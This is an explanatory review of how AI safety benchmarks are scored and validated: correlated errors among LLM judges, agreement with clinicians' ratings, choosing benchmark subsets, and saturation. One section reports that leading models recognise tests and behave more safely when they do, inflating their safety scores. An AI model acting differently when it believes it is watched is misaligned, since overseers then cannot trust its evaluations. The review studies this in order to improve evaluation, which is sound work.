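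Some answers are hard to grade, which could make judges err together even if they share no flaw. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among sentence pairs on which people disagreed to a similar extent. The average correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of the overlap. However, the cases that are hard for language models may differ from those that are hard for people, and the majority view is a questionable standard where people are closely divided.

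Shared errors make agreement between judges weaker evidence than it appears. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 sentence pairs and wrong on 9% of them. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never produce that result. Treating every vote as a separate observation can also create false confidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 answer pairs from one category of questions and tested whether the judges preferred one set of answers to the other. In 28% of the samples, the difference was statistically significant when they counted all 1,000 votes separately but not when they counted each pair once.

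### Does a mixed panel help?

Choosing judges from different companies only slightly reduces the overlap in their errors. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation slightly, from 0.39 to 0.46.

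Scarinci and colleagues found a clearer benefit from mixing model families. Three families with one prompt each reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. This suggests that adding a model from another family helps more than adding a prompt, although neither provides an independent vote.

Errors overlap much less between models of different strength. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. Adding five small judges to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83.

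A higher effective number of judges does not guarantee better verdicts, because weak judges may differ from strong ones mainly by making more mistakes. On the same 400 answer pairs, three leading judges were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. The mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time. The ten small judges were equivalent to 3.75 independent judges on these pairs but were right only 60.3% of the time, with ties counted as errors.

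On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset of human preferences between answers, the mixed panel did best, scoring 71.3% against 68.0% for the three leading judges. Individually, those three averaged 71% accuracy there, compared with 92% on the general set, and their errors correlated at 0.60. A judge's high accuracy on general questions is therefore a poor guide to how well it grades safety.

Results also differ on whether a panel beats its best member. Kohli's panel was 0.2 points better than the best single judge on the main data set, but 6.5 and 2.5 points worse on two others. In the product study, the panel beat each individual judge, reaching 95.0% agreement with the final labels. That figure is inflated, since 89% of the labels became final without human review because the panel agreed with them. In an audit of 400 such labels, an expert overturned 3%. It is also hard to identify the best judge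 before scoring them all against trusted labels, so a developer without such labels might pick a worse one.

None of these four studies ranked models by safety. Grading errors that affect all models equally don't change the ranking, but if a panel of judges misses harm mainly in polished writing, a model that writes well will score too high on every benchmark the panel grades. Adding judges would help if only some of them had this weakness, but if they all have it, neither more judges nor more answers will correct the ranking.

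### Models that recognise a test

An evaluator using generalizability theory can detect an interaction between models and a condition only by varying that condition. If every run uses the same kind of judge, any advantage it gives a model becomes part of $\sigma_M^2$ and looks like a lasting difference between models. Hardy and colleagues warn that a benchmark can be reliable but invalid. As the evaluator adds tasks, the estimated reliability can approach 1 even though a component shared across tasks but unrelated to safety still limits the scores' correlation with real safety.

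Automated evaluations almost always measure how a model behaves in a test rather than in ordinary use. Some models recognise tests from clues such as an implausible scenario, a tidy file system or a request that resembles a published benchmark. If a model behaves more safely when it recognises a test, its scores will overstate how safe it is in ordinary use, and adding a benchmark with similar clues will repeat the error.

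Leading models recognise tests often enough that their developers now discuss it in safety reports, and outside testers have reported it too. The measured rate ranges from a small share of runs to a large one, depending on the model and on how realistic the scenario is. Most counts rely on what models write in their reasoning, so they miss cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it, and they include remarks that have no effect on what the model does. In some experiments, models behaved harmfully more often after researchers made them less inclined to treat a scenario as a test. This suggests that recognition sometimes changes behaviour, though the size of the effect in ordinary use is unknown.

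A model's ability to recognise tests could reverse a safety ranking. In an invented example, model A helps with 2% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 10% when it doesn't, while model B helps with 5% in either case. If A recognises nine tests in ten, its measured rate is 2.8%, so it looks safer than B, although it is twice as likely to help in real use. Ten more benchmarks of this kind would narrow the margin of error around 2.8%. A single benchmark realistic enough that A recognises it only one time in five would give A a rate of 8.4% and rank the two models correctly.

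If every model behaved more carefully to the same extent when it recognised a test, the ranking would stay the same, but the measured rates of unsafe behaviour would still be too low and could mislead anyone deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Expert review does not necessarily solve this problem. Experts who read answers from the same recognisable tests see the same unusually careful behaviour, so their ratings can agree closely with the automated scores and be wrong in the same direction.

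## How closely do automated scores agree with experts, and does agreement rise with more benchmarks?

Experts often disagree when rating the same AI answer, which limits how closely any automated score can correlate with their ratings. A correlation of 0.5 may be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how much the experts agree with each other.

### The limit set by disagreement among experts

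Random errors weaken the correlation between a test and expert ratings just as they do between two benchmarks. Psychologists call this attenuation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_{\text{test}}\;\rho_{\text{experts}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation without random errors, and $\rho_{\text{test}}$ and $\rho_{\text{experts}}$ are the reliabilities of the test and of the expert ratings. For a perfect test, $r_{\text{true}}$ and $\rho_{\text{test}}$ are both 1, so the highest observable correlation is the square root of the experts' reliability.

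That limit can be low. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked doctors to rate chatbots' replies to simulated users with mental health problems. A single doctor's rating had a reliability of only 0.31. Averaging several doctors' ratings cancels part of their random error. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of such an average, which for three doctors is 3 × 0.31/(1 + 2 × 0.31), or 0.57.

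| Doctors averaged | Reliability of their rating | Highest correlation for a perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

If a developer compares a test with one such doctor and finds a correlation of 0.5, the test may still be excellent, because the correlation would be 0.90 without the doctor's random errors.

Noisy expert ratings also make the gain from a larger suite look smaller. In the earlier example, where each benchmark correlates 0.5 with expert judgement and with the others, increasing the suite from four benchmarks to sixteen raises agreement across models from 0.63 to 0.69. If agreement were measured against a single rater with a reliability of 0.31, it would rise only from 0.35 to 0.38.

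If all ten doctors share a mistaken view of what a chatbot should do, averaging their scores does not remove the mistake, and a test built on the same view will look better than it is.

### Agreement on single answers

In SIM-VAIL, a framework built by Weilnhammer and colleagues, one language model plays a user with a condition such as depression or psychosis and an aim such as getting a false belief confirmed. A second model, the LLM judge, scores each chatbot reply from 1 (safe) to 10 (clearly harmful). The researchers ran 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Then 27 doctors with verified licences gave 488 ratings of 375 exchanges, each made up of one user message and one reply. The doctors did not know which chatbot had written the reply or how the judge had scored it.

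Across exchanges, the automated judge's scores correlated with a doctor's ratings at 0.49, while two doctors' ratings of the same exchange correlated at 0.41. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the automated ratings are at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgement.

Beating that 0.41 is easier than it sounds, because the correlation between two doctors contains the random errors of both, while the correlation between judge and doctor contains those of only one. If 0.41 is the reliability of a single doctor, the judge would correlate 0.49/√0.41, or 0.77, with the average of an unlimited number of doctors. One doctor would correlate 0.64 with that average and the mean of two doctors 0.76. So the judge did about as well as two doctors together. (The relevant reliability here is 0.41 and not 0.31 because the researchers subtracted each doctor's average before computing the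 correlations. The lower figure comes from a measure that normally also counts differences in harshness between doctors as error.)

The estimate is rough because only 104 exchanges had ratings from at least two doctors, which puts the 95% interval for the 0.41 at about 0.24 to 0.56. Over that range, the judge's correlation with the unlimited average could be anywhere from 0.65 to 1. The researchers also picked similar numbers of exchanges at each of the judge's ten score levels, which tends to give a higher correlation than a random sample would. The doctors were not necessarily specialists. Of the ten who named a specialty, six were family doctors or general practitioners and none was a psychiatrist.

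Agreement was much higher in a study of suicide risk. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested VERA-MH, an automated benchmark of how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. Language models played ten simulated users in 90 conversations with three chatbots. Three of six licensed clinicians independently rated each conversation on five points, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it directed the user to human care. For each point, they chose best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant.

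The clinicians' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82). Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Three clinicians rated each of 450 points, giving 1,350 pairs of ratings, of which 229 (17%) disagreed. If the clinicians had chosen at random, using each of the four options as often as they actually did, about 72% of pairs would have disagreed. Alpha is one minus the ratio of actual to chance disagreement, calculated here from unrounded figures.

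With GPT-4o as the judge, alpha between the judge and the clinicians' majority rating was 0.81, and alphas for three other judges ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. When clinicians disagreed with one another, the most common split was between ratings of best practice and high potential for harm.

Alpha and a correlation are different measures, so 0.77 and 0.41 can't be compared directly, but the study designs suggest why the VERA-MH clinicians were more consistent. They read whole conversations, filled in a form of 30 specific items, trained together beforehand and got feedback after every 30 conversations. All six worked for Spring Health, the company behind VERA-MH. Such training makes expert ratings more reliable, but it also means the 0.81 only shows that a language model applies the form much as trained clinicians do. Clinicians who had never seen the form might still reach different conclusions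 about which chatbots are safe.

In the same study, the GPT-4o judge gave one of the two better ratings on 287 of the 450 points. Comparing each of these with the ratings of three clinicians gives 861 comparisons, and in 61 of them (7%) the clinician had rated the behaviour as having high potential for harm. When the judge rated behaviour as having high potential for harm, clinicians gave one of the two better ratings in 18% of comparisons. The 7% is low partly because most of the behaviour was acceptable to begin with. Of the points that most clinicians rated as having high potential for harm, the four judges caught between 77% and 85%, which Bentley and colleagues call moderate.

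Two other comparisons report close agreement on single answers. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) has a scoring guide for each of its 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security. Experts with over ten years in the field scored one answer to each question, and the LLM judge's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with theirs (0.96 on factual criteria and 0.78 on criteria such as tone). The researchers had revised the judge's instructions until the correlation stopped improving, so it may be lower on new answers. *SafeRBench* (2025), a benchmark of the safety of models' reasoning, reports that GPT-4o matched 35 "qualified annotators" more than 84% of the time, a raw percentage that doesn't account for agreement by chance.

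### From answers to models

High agreement on answers says little about whether a judge ranks models correctly, because most of the variation in scores usually lies between answers from the same model. Suppose 95% of the variation in expert scores is of this kind and only 5% is between the models' averages, and the judge's scores divide in the same way. If the judge correlates 0.8 with experts within each model, the correlation across all answers is

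$$0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05\,b$$

where $b$ is the correlation between the models' averages. If the judge puts the models in the right order with the right spacing, $b$ is 1 and the overall correlation is 0.81. If it reverses the order completely, $b$ is −1 and the overall correlation is still 0.71. Nobody could tell from a single figure in this range which of the two had happened.

Automated judges treat models differently. In the VERA-MH study, alpha between the GPT-4o judge and the clinicians' majority was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o but 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. The conversations themselves may explain part of the gap, since the clinicians also agreed with one another most about GPT-4o. In SIM-VAIL, judges scoring text from exactly the same model as themselves gave it lower (safer) scores than other judges did. Such a bias barely affects the correlation across answers but moves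 the model up the ranking.

Neither study ranked models by expert ratings. VERA-MH covered only three chatbots. SIM-VAIL covered nine, but the doctors saw a sample balanced by the judge's scores, so a very safe chatbot's rare bad replies appeared more often than they would in ordinary use. Averaging the doctors' ratings for that chatbot would make it look worse than it is.

### Agreement across models

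Three studies come closer to answering this question by comparing automated scores with people's ratings of several models. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots misuse stored information about a user. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmarks with votes on chat answers. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) does the same for 160 benchmarks and four models that are now old.

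| Study | Models rated | Raters | Automated score | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | 8 | Six annotators | Failure rate on one benchmark | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Huang and colleagues | 10 | Visitors to a conference and a website | Median of 12 benchmarks | 0.72, then 0.30 |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 4 | 2,104 paid annotators | 160 benchmarks, one at a time | Mostly high, but negative for safety |

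The raters in RSI Arena were ordinary users, and those in Schaeffer and colleagues' study were paid members of the public or contractors, not safety specialists. In the main text, Pulipaka and colleagues describe their raters only as annotators.

PersistBench found the closest agreement between automated scores and human judgements. It measures how often chatbots bring up stored facts where they don't belong, and how often they agree with a user's stored beliefs when the question calls for an objective answer. A statistical model turned the annotators' judgements into a ranking of eight chatbots, which correlated 0.90 with the automated scores for the first failure and 0.88 for the second. These figures ignore the signs, since a high failure rate should go with a low ranking. With eight chatbots, the 95% interval for the 0.90 runs from about 0.52 to 0.98.

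The judge was much less accurate on single answers. In a test on 50 answers, it exactly matched the median human score on a five-point scale only 56% of the time. Its ranking could still be good because each failure rate covers 200 items, and errors that affect all models alike mostly cancel. The result supports PersistBench's scoring method, but the annotators did not address whether the two failures matter for a model's overall safety.

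### What users' votes show about larger suites

RSI Arena is the best available comparison between one benchmark and many, although it concerns general usefulness. Ten AI agents each trained a chat model from the same starting point. Huang and colleagues scored the ten models on 20 benchmarks, and visitors asked their own questions and chose between two anonymous answers. To summarize a model's benchmark results, they measured how much of the gap between the starting model and NVIDIA's finished version it had closed on each of twelve capability benchmarks, then took the median.

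In the first round, this median correlated 0.73 with the users' ratings, or 0.72 after an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. A single benchmark, WildBench, which uses an LLM judge to grade chat answers, did better, with a correlation of 0.95. Scores on mathematics competitions did not predict the ratings. The correlation was 0.10 for one competition and −0.30 for another, and the model with the best score on the first came eighth of ten in the users' ratings.

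When the best of 20 benchmarks is picked afterwards, its high correlation could be luck. With ten models, a correlation needs to exceed about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, and on average one in 20 unrelated benchmarks would pass that threshold by chance. But WildBench's 0.95 is far above the threshold, and its correlation was still 0.79 in a second round, which used new votes after the agents had trained their models further using the users' earlier votes. The median correlation of twelve benchmarks fell from 0.72 to 0.30 (0.19 without the adjustment), though chance could explain that fall, since ten models are too few to distinguish the two values reliably.

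WildBench probably did well because it grades chat answers, much as the voters did. It may also share their biases. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes in the first round. A model's typical answer length correlated 0.78 with its unadjusted rating, so length alone predicted the votes slightly better than twelve benchmarks did.

Users' votes are also a poor substitute for expert judgement of safety. Between the two rounds, one model gained 68 rating points relative to NVIDIA's version, while its score on StrongREJECT, which measures how usefully a model helps with harmful requests, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Voters mostly asked for things like explanations and advice, so they had little chance to notice that the model had become more helpful with harmful requests.

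### Four models and 160 benchmarks

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four chat models from Meta's Llama 2 family, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. At least three annotators compared each model's answer with that of GPT-3.5, using a seven-point scale, on more than 11,000 single prompts and 2,000 longer conversations. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with most kinds of human rating. The exceptions included safety, adversarial harmfulness and adversarial dishonesty, where models that did better on the benchmarks tended to get worse ratings from annotators.

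Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that the safety evaluations may not be very good. Data from four models cannot show whether either explanation is right, because a correlation across so few has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. The four models also differ mainly in size, so any quantity that falls with size will correlate negatively with nearly every benchmark.

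The paper also reports that the table of correlations between benchmarks and human ratings has only three underlying dimensions, which is the maximum possible with four models. Calculating correlations involves subtracting the average score across the models, after which any three of the four scores determine the last. Adding more benchmarks or human ratings would not raise this limit.

### Fitting expert ratings with too many benchmarks

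When there are too few models, a weighted sum of benchmarks overfits. It perfectly matches the ratings used to choose its weights, including the errors in those ratings.

Overfitting can make agreement seem to rise with every benchmark while predictions get worse. Take the example with all correlations at 0.5 again, and suppose an analyst has expert ratings for $n = 20$ models. If scores are normally distributed and the analyst chooses the weights of $k$ benchmarks by least squares, the expected squared error for a new model is

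$$(1-R_k^2)\,\frac{(n+1)(n-2)}{n\,(n-k-2)}$$

where $R_k^2$ is the R squared that the best possible weights would give. The fraction is the price of estimating the weights from 20 models, and it grows quickly as $k$ approaches $n$.

| Benchmarks | R squared on the 20 fitted models | R squared with the best possible weights | R squared on new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
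| 4 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.47 | −4.0 |

R squared on new models is negative when the predictions are worse than giving every model the average rating. With sixteen benchmarks, the analyst would see a nearly perfect fit on the 20 rated models but make useless predictions for new ones. The problem is estimating sixteen weights from so few models, not the benchmarks themselves. A plain average of the same sixteen benchmarks requires estimating only a slope and an intercept, and would give an R squared of 0.41 on new models. Fitted weights would do about as well if experts had rated 200 models instead of 20.

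The last column shows what an analyst would find by testing the weights on held-out models, which weren't used to choose the weights. The analyst also has to choose the benchmarks before looking at the held-out ratings, because picking the best four of 100 benchmarks overfits in the same way as choosing weights. The held-out models should come from different developers than the models used to choose the weights, since a model's ratings are easy to predict from those of its close relatives.

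For each kind of human rating, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted about 150 weights to three of the four models and used them to predict the fourth model's rating, leaving out each model in turn. Infinitely many sets of weights fit three models exactly, so an exact fit is not evidence that the benchmarks predict human ratings. The predictions for the omitted model were still close to the real ratings in most cases, but the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from this.

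This is probably because all four models belong to one family. If ratings and benchmark scores both change smoothly with size, the results for the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter models are enough to estimate those for the 34 billion parameter model. Predicting from size alone might work just as well, and comparing the two methods would show what the benchmarks add. A better test would use models from other developers, trained in other ways.

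### Does agreement rise with the number of benchmarks?

No published study seems to plot agreement with safety experts against the number of benchmarks in a suite. Such a study would need experts to rate a large set of models. Researchers would then compare those ratings with the models' scores on random selections of two, four, eight and more benchmarks.

The main obstacle is the number of models needed. In the example with correlations of 0.5, detecting the rise in agreement from one benchmark to four would take about 120 rated models (for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level). Detecting the smaller rise from four to sixteen would take about 230 even if the expert ratings contained no errors, and about 550 if they were as reliable as the average of three doctors in SIM-VAIL. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 models, without expert ratings.

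In place of such a study, there is only indirect evidence. RSI Arena shows that a larger set of benchmarks can agree less well with people than one well-chosen benchmark, but its raters were users judging usefulness. The rest of the evidence comes from comparing safety benchmarks with one another, and how much they agree limits how closely they can all match experts.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared the rankings of twelve recent models on four benchmarks covering three kinds of risk. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four random ones, was only 0.10. The average Spearman correlation between the four benchmark rankings and any other ranking cannot exceed the square root of W, here about 0.32. The benchmarks would therefore, on average, agree poorly with experts, however the experts ranked these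 models.

The average of the four benchmarks might still match the experts' ranking closely, even though no single benchmark did, if experts cared equally about all the risks tested and each benchmark measured its own risk well. In that case, each benchmark added to the suite would increase agreement with experts substantially until every risk had a test. But four noisy benchmarks that measured nothing of interest would also produce a low W.

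The agent benchmarks that Wang and colleagues tested also correlated weakly with each other, with a median correlation of 0.22 across 18 models. By the formula for the agreement of an average, a suite with correlations this low would need about 33 benchmarks to reach 95% of its ceiling, compared with ten at a correlation of 0.5. Agreement with experts could therefore keep rising for longer in safety suites than in capability suites as benchmarks are added. The ceiling depends on how strongly each benchmark correlates with expert ratings of the same models, which nobody has measured for most safety benchmarks.

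## Which benchmarks should a suite include?

A developer may want a small suite that ranks models as a large one would, a suite whose score predicts expert judgement, or a suite with a test for every serious hazard. These aims lead to different choices, because a benchmark that is redundant for one can be essential for another.

### A selection by hand

Suppose a developer wants to predict expert ratings of models and has room for two of three benchmarks. Across models, benchmark A has a correlation of 0.60 with the expert ratings, B 0.58 and C 0.40. The correlation between A and B is 0.9, and C has a correlation of 0.3 with each of them.

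A goes in first. As before, a second benchmark helps by departing from the correlation it would have if it merely repeated A (for B, 0.9 × 0.60, or 0.54). With the best weights, the results are:

| Second benchmark | Correlation with experts | If it only repeated A | Gain in R squared | Agreement together with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.008 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.053 | 0.64 |

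C adds about six times as much as B, although B is much the better test on its own.

B becomes the better choice to pair with A if the aim is to reproduce the average of a larger suite containing A, B, C and a third near-duplicate, D. Like A and B, D correlates 0.9 with the other two near-duplicates and 0.3 with C. The plain average of A and B correlates 0.95 with the average of all four, compared with 0.93 for the average of A and C. B is better because three of the four scores in the full suite measure nearly the same thing, and the smaller suite has to give it the same emphasis. Giving A three times the weight of C would raise the correlation to 0.97.

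If a suite aims to cover hazards and C is the only test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, the suite must include C regardless of how its scores correlate with those of other benchmarks.

The same conflict appears in real data from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Sha and Zhao tested every set of four of its six benchmarks and compared each set's ranking of 4,576 models with the full ranking. IFEval, BBH, MATH and MMLU-Pro came closest, with a Kendall's tau of 0.943, which means that about 97% of model pairs stayed in the same order. The worst set reached 0.764, or about 88%. The best set includes both BBH and MMLU-Pro, although they are near-duplicates.

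Three benchmarks that Sha and Zhao chose because they overlap little (IFEval, MATH and MuSR) reached only 0.837, and five of the original top ten models dropped out. These results don't make them a bad selection, because the search scores a subset by how closely it matches the leaderboard, including the leaderboard's double counting of whatever BBH and MMLU-Pro share. Nobody has shown that the leaderboard's ranking is the right one.

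### Greedy selection

With more candidates, trying every combination soon becomes impractical. There are about 4.2 million ways to choose five of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Greedy selection starts with the best subject, then repeatedly adds whichever one improves the set most. It evaluates only 275 sets to choose five subjects.

Greedy selection can miss the best set of benchmarks, but the loss is limited if the measure of a set's value meets two conditions. Adding a benchmark must never lower the value, and the measure must be submodular, meaning that a benchmark adds at least as much to a small set as to any larger set that contains the small one. Submodularity formalizes diminishing returns.

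The limit follows in a few steps. Let $V$ be the value of the best possible set of $k$ benchmarks. Adding all of that set to the current selection would raise its value to at least $V$. By submodularity, the separate gains from its $k$ members add up to at least the current shortfall, so at least one member would close $1/k$ of it. Greedy selection takes the largest gain available, so each step multiplies the shortfall by at most $1-1/k$. After $k$ steps it is at most

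$$\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^k V \le \frac{V}{e}$$

and the greedy set has at least $1-1/e$ of the best possible value, or 63%.

One measure that meets both conditions is facility location, named after the problem of placing a few warehouses close to many customers. It credits every benchmark $j$ in the full collection with its correlation with the most similar benchmark in the selected set $S$:

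$$F(S) = \sum_j \max_{i \in S} r_{ij}$$

Negative correlations count as zero. In the example with four benchmarks, A alone scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3, or 3.1, and C alone scores 1.9. Once A is in the suite, C adds 0.7 and B adds 0.1, so greedy selection picks A first and then C.

The guarantee does not cover predicting expert judgement, because R squared is not submodular. For example, the suppressor described earlier, a perfect measure of the irrelevant part of the scores, adds nothing to R squared by itself but adds 0.267 alongside four ordinary benchmarks. A developer can still use greedy selection to predict expert judgement, but there is no fixed limit on how far the result may fall short of the best selection.

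### How few benchmarks reproduce a large table?

Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, compared seven selection methods on eleven tables of public scores, most of them for capability. Each method typically used nine tenths of the models to choose a few benchmarks. A linear model then predicted the remaining models' scores on all the other benchmarks. The table gives the share of variance predicted from five benchmarks:

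| Source of scores | Models | Benchmarks or subtests | Facility location | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 5,452 | 57 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard subtests | About 4,500 | 42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Nine leaderboards combined | 118 | 114 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| BenchPress (papers and developers' reports) | 83 | 49 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

On MMLU, almost any five subjects will do, because the scores follow one dominant factor. The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. BenchPress has only a third of its possible scores, so too few models have scores on any given pair of benchmarks to estimate the correlations well. No method did significantly better on it than picking benchmarks at random. A developer with a small, incomplete table of safety scores probably faces a similar problem.

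Facility location and the closely related explained variance predicted best wherever the data were good enough. Explained variance measures how well the whole selected set predicts each benchmark, not just how well the best single member does. Smola calls both "coverage" objectives because they reward a set for how well it predicts everything in the table. Across 32 comparisons, facility location was never significantly worse than any of the five other methods, and it was significantly better than each method in 15 to 22 comparisons.

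Two of the losing methods come from research on where to place sensors, and they choose benchmarks for the information in their scores. One of them, entropy, adds the benchmark that the selected ones predict worst, but that benchmark may be unlike all the others and so predict none of them. The other, mutual information, tends to pick a benchmark that the rest predict well, even if it doesn't predict them. On the combined leaderboards, it usually picked a chat benchmark called Arena-Hard-Auto first. By the method's estimate, the other benchmarks explained 95% of the variance in that score, but the score alone predicted only 17% of the variance in the others, compared with 53% for MMLU's astronomy questions. An earlier version of Smola's paper recommended mutual information based on a comparison that turned out to depend on rounding errors.

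Facility location can also select a poor benchmark when a suite is small. If the four-benchmark example had a fifth candidate that was pure noise, it would represent no other benchmark, yet its gain after A would be 1, compared with 0.7 for C.

Wang used a related measure on the twelve benchmarks from both versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. For the 148 strongest models, seven of the twelve gave 90% coverage. Here too, coverage means a share of the variance in the score table, not a share of what matters about a model. High coverage also doesn't necessarily preserve the ranking especially well. Seven benchmarks chosen greedily on the earliest quarter of models ranked the latest quarter with a tau of 0.876, while seven random ones averaged 0.887. When only two benchmarks were selected, greedy selection did help, with a tau of 0.71 compared with 0.53 for random selection.

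Wang's claim that the 63% guarantee also holds for this measure looks doubtful, because Smola gives an example of five benchmarks in which explained variance, a closely related measure, is not submodular.

Benchmarks selected from one kind may predict little about another kind. Smola left out one group of benchmarks at a time, chose five from the rest and used them to predict the missing group. On the combined leaderboards, five benchmarks chosen by facility location predicted 28% of the variance in the missing groups, the same as five chosen at random. Someone who trims a capability suite with these methods therefore has no reason to expect the trimmed suite to track deception or misuse.

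A suite can drop fewer of its safety benchmarks. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, scores on one agent benchmark typically predict only about 5% of the variance in scores on another. None of these subset searches used expert ratings, so they show how to reproduce a table of scores from part of it, but not whether those scores agree with experts.

### Using fewer items from each benchmark

A developer can also keep every benchmark and shorten it. In the item response model described earlier, the information that item $j$ gives about a model with ability $\theta$ is

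$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,\bigl(1-P_j(\theta)\bigr)$$

where $P_j(\theta)$ is the chance of passing and $a_j$ is the item's discrimination. Information is highest when the chance is one half. An item with a discrimination of 2 then gives 1 unit, and an item with a discrimination of 1 gives 0.25, so ten of the first kind are worth forty of the second. If the model passes 99% of the time, even the sharper item gives only 0.04.

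A short fixed test uses the items that are most informative across the whole range of models. An adaptive test gives each model the item that is most informative at the current estimate of that model's ability, updates the estimate from the answer, and repeats.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried both on their eight safety benchmarks, choosing items with three quarters of the models and checking the results on the rest. They built three fixed tests of 25 items, one for each of their three safety factors. Together, the tests use less than 2% of the suite. The correlations between the short tests' rankings and the full rankings were:

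| Factor | Chosen 25 items | Random 25 items |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The largest savings came from adaptive testing within single benchmarks. About ten adaptively chosen items reproduced the model rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, which cut the cost of running those benchmarks by 97–99%. The estimated scores had 18–34% less error than estimates from ten random items.

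Careful item selection matters less as the test gets longer. With 50 items, random selection estimated the full score at least as well as adaptive testing on five of the eight benchmarks. Using 50 random items from HarmBench would still save 83% of its cost, without any item response model. Most of the saving is possible because the benchmarks are much longer than ranking a varied group of models requires.

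A short test is much worse at finding rare failures. Suppose a model helps with one harmful request in 100, and its failures fall at random among the items. Ten items would show no failure 90% of the time, and 25 items 78% of the time. All 296 items that the study kept from HarmBench would show no failure only 5% of the time. Estimated scores can also be too rough for close comparisons. The short truthfulness test had a typical error of about five percentage points when estimating TruthfulQA scores. An error that large is larger than the difference between 1.4% and 5.7% in Gray Swan's table of chemical misuse.

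Shortening a benchmark saves money but doesn't increase coverage, meaning the range of properties tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that reproducing a benchmark with fewer items doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in use. For example, if a benchmark contains only harmful requests, a ten-item version still doesn't test how a model handles benign ones. Coverage grows only if the developer spends the savings on testing something else.

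### When past correlations mislead

All these methods use earlier models to choose benchmarks for future ones. Smola tested this approach by choosing benchmarks using older models, then predicting the scores of newer ones. The selections seemed to hold up well at first. Five benchmarks chosen using 30 models from the first release of HELM Lite, a shortened version of Stanford's benchmarking project, predicted 72% of the variance among 61 later models.

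But that figure measures variation around the older models' average, so predicting that newer models would be different as a group raises it. It fell to 37% when measured around the newer models' own average. On scores from Epoch AI, with models released from January 2025 as the new group, the same change lowered the share from 64% to −96%. This means the predictions were much worse than giving every new model the new group's average.

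Developers may also tune their models to a small published selection and neglect the other benchmarks. Smola recommends running the full suite occasionally. Wang suggests keeping four benchmarks permanently and rotating the others, which would make it harder to tune a model to the whole selection.

Benchmarks also saturate. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are close together but well below that level, they call it stagnation, and a better generation of models may make the benchmark useful again. They found that 29 of 60 widely used text benchmarks were saturated, and that older benchmarks were saturated more often.

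Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with its standard error:

$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right]$$

The saturation index is close to 1 when the gap between the best and fifth-best models is small compared with the noise. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the index uses a standard error calculated as if a benchmark with $n$ items had only $\sqrt{n}$. If the best model scores 95% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 93.5%, the index treats the benchmark as having 100 questions and gives 0.81, which counts as high saturation. With all 10,000 questions, the gap would be more than four standard errors and the index would be practically zero.

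When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation categories, but their ranking by saturation changed little. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the estimate that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated. The study also found that keeping test data private did little to prevent saturation, but the evidence for this is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

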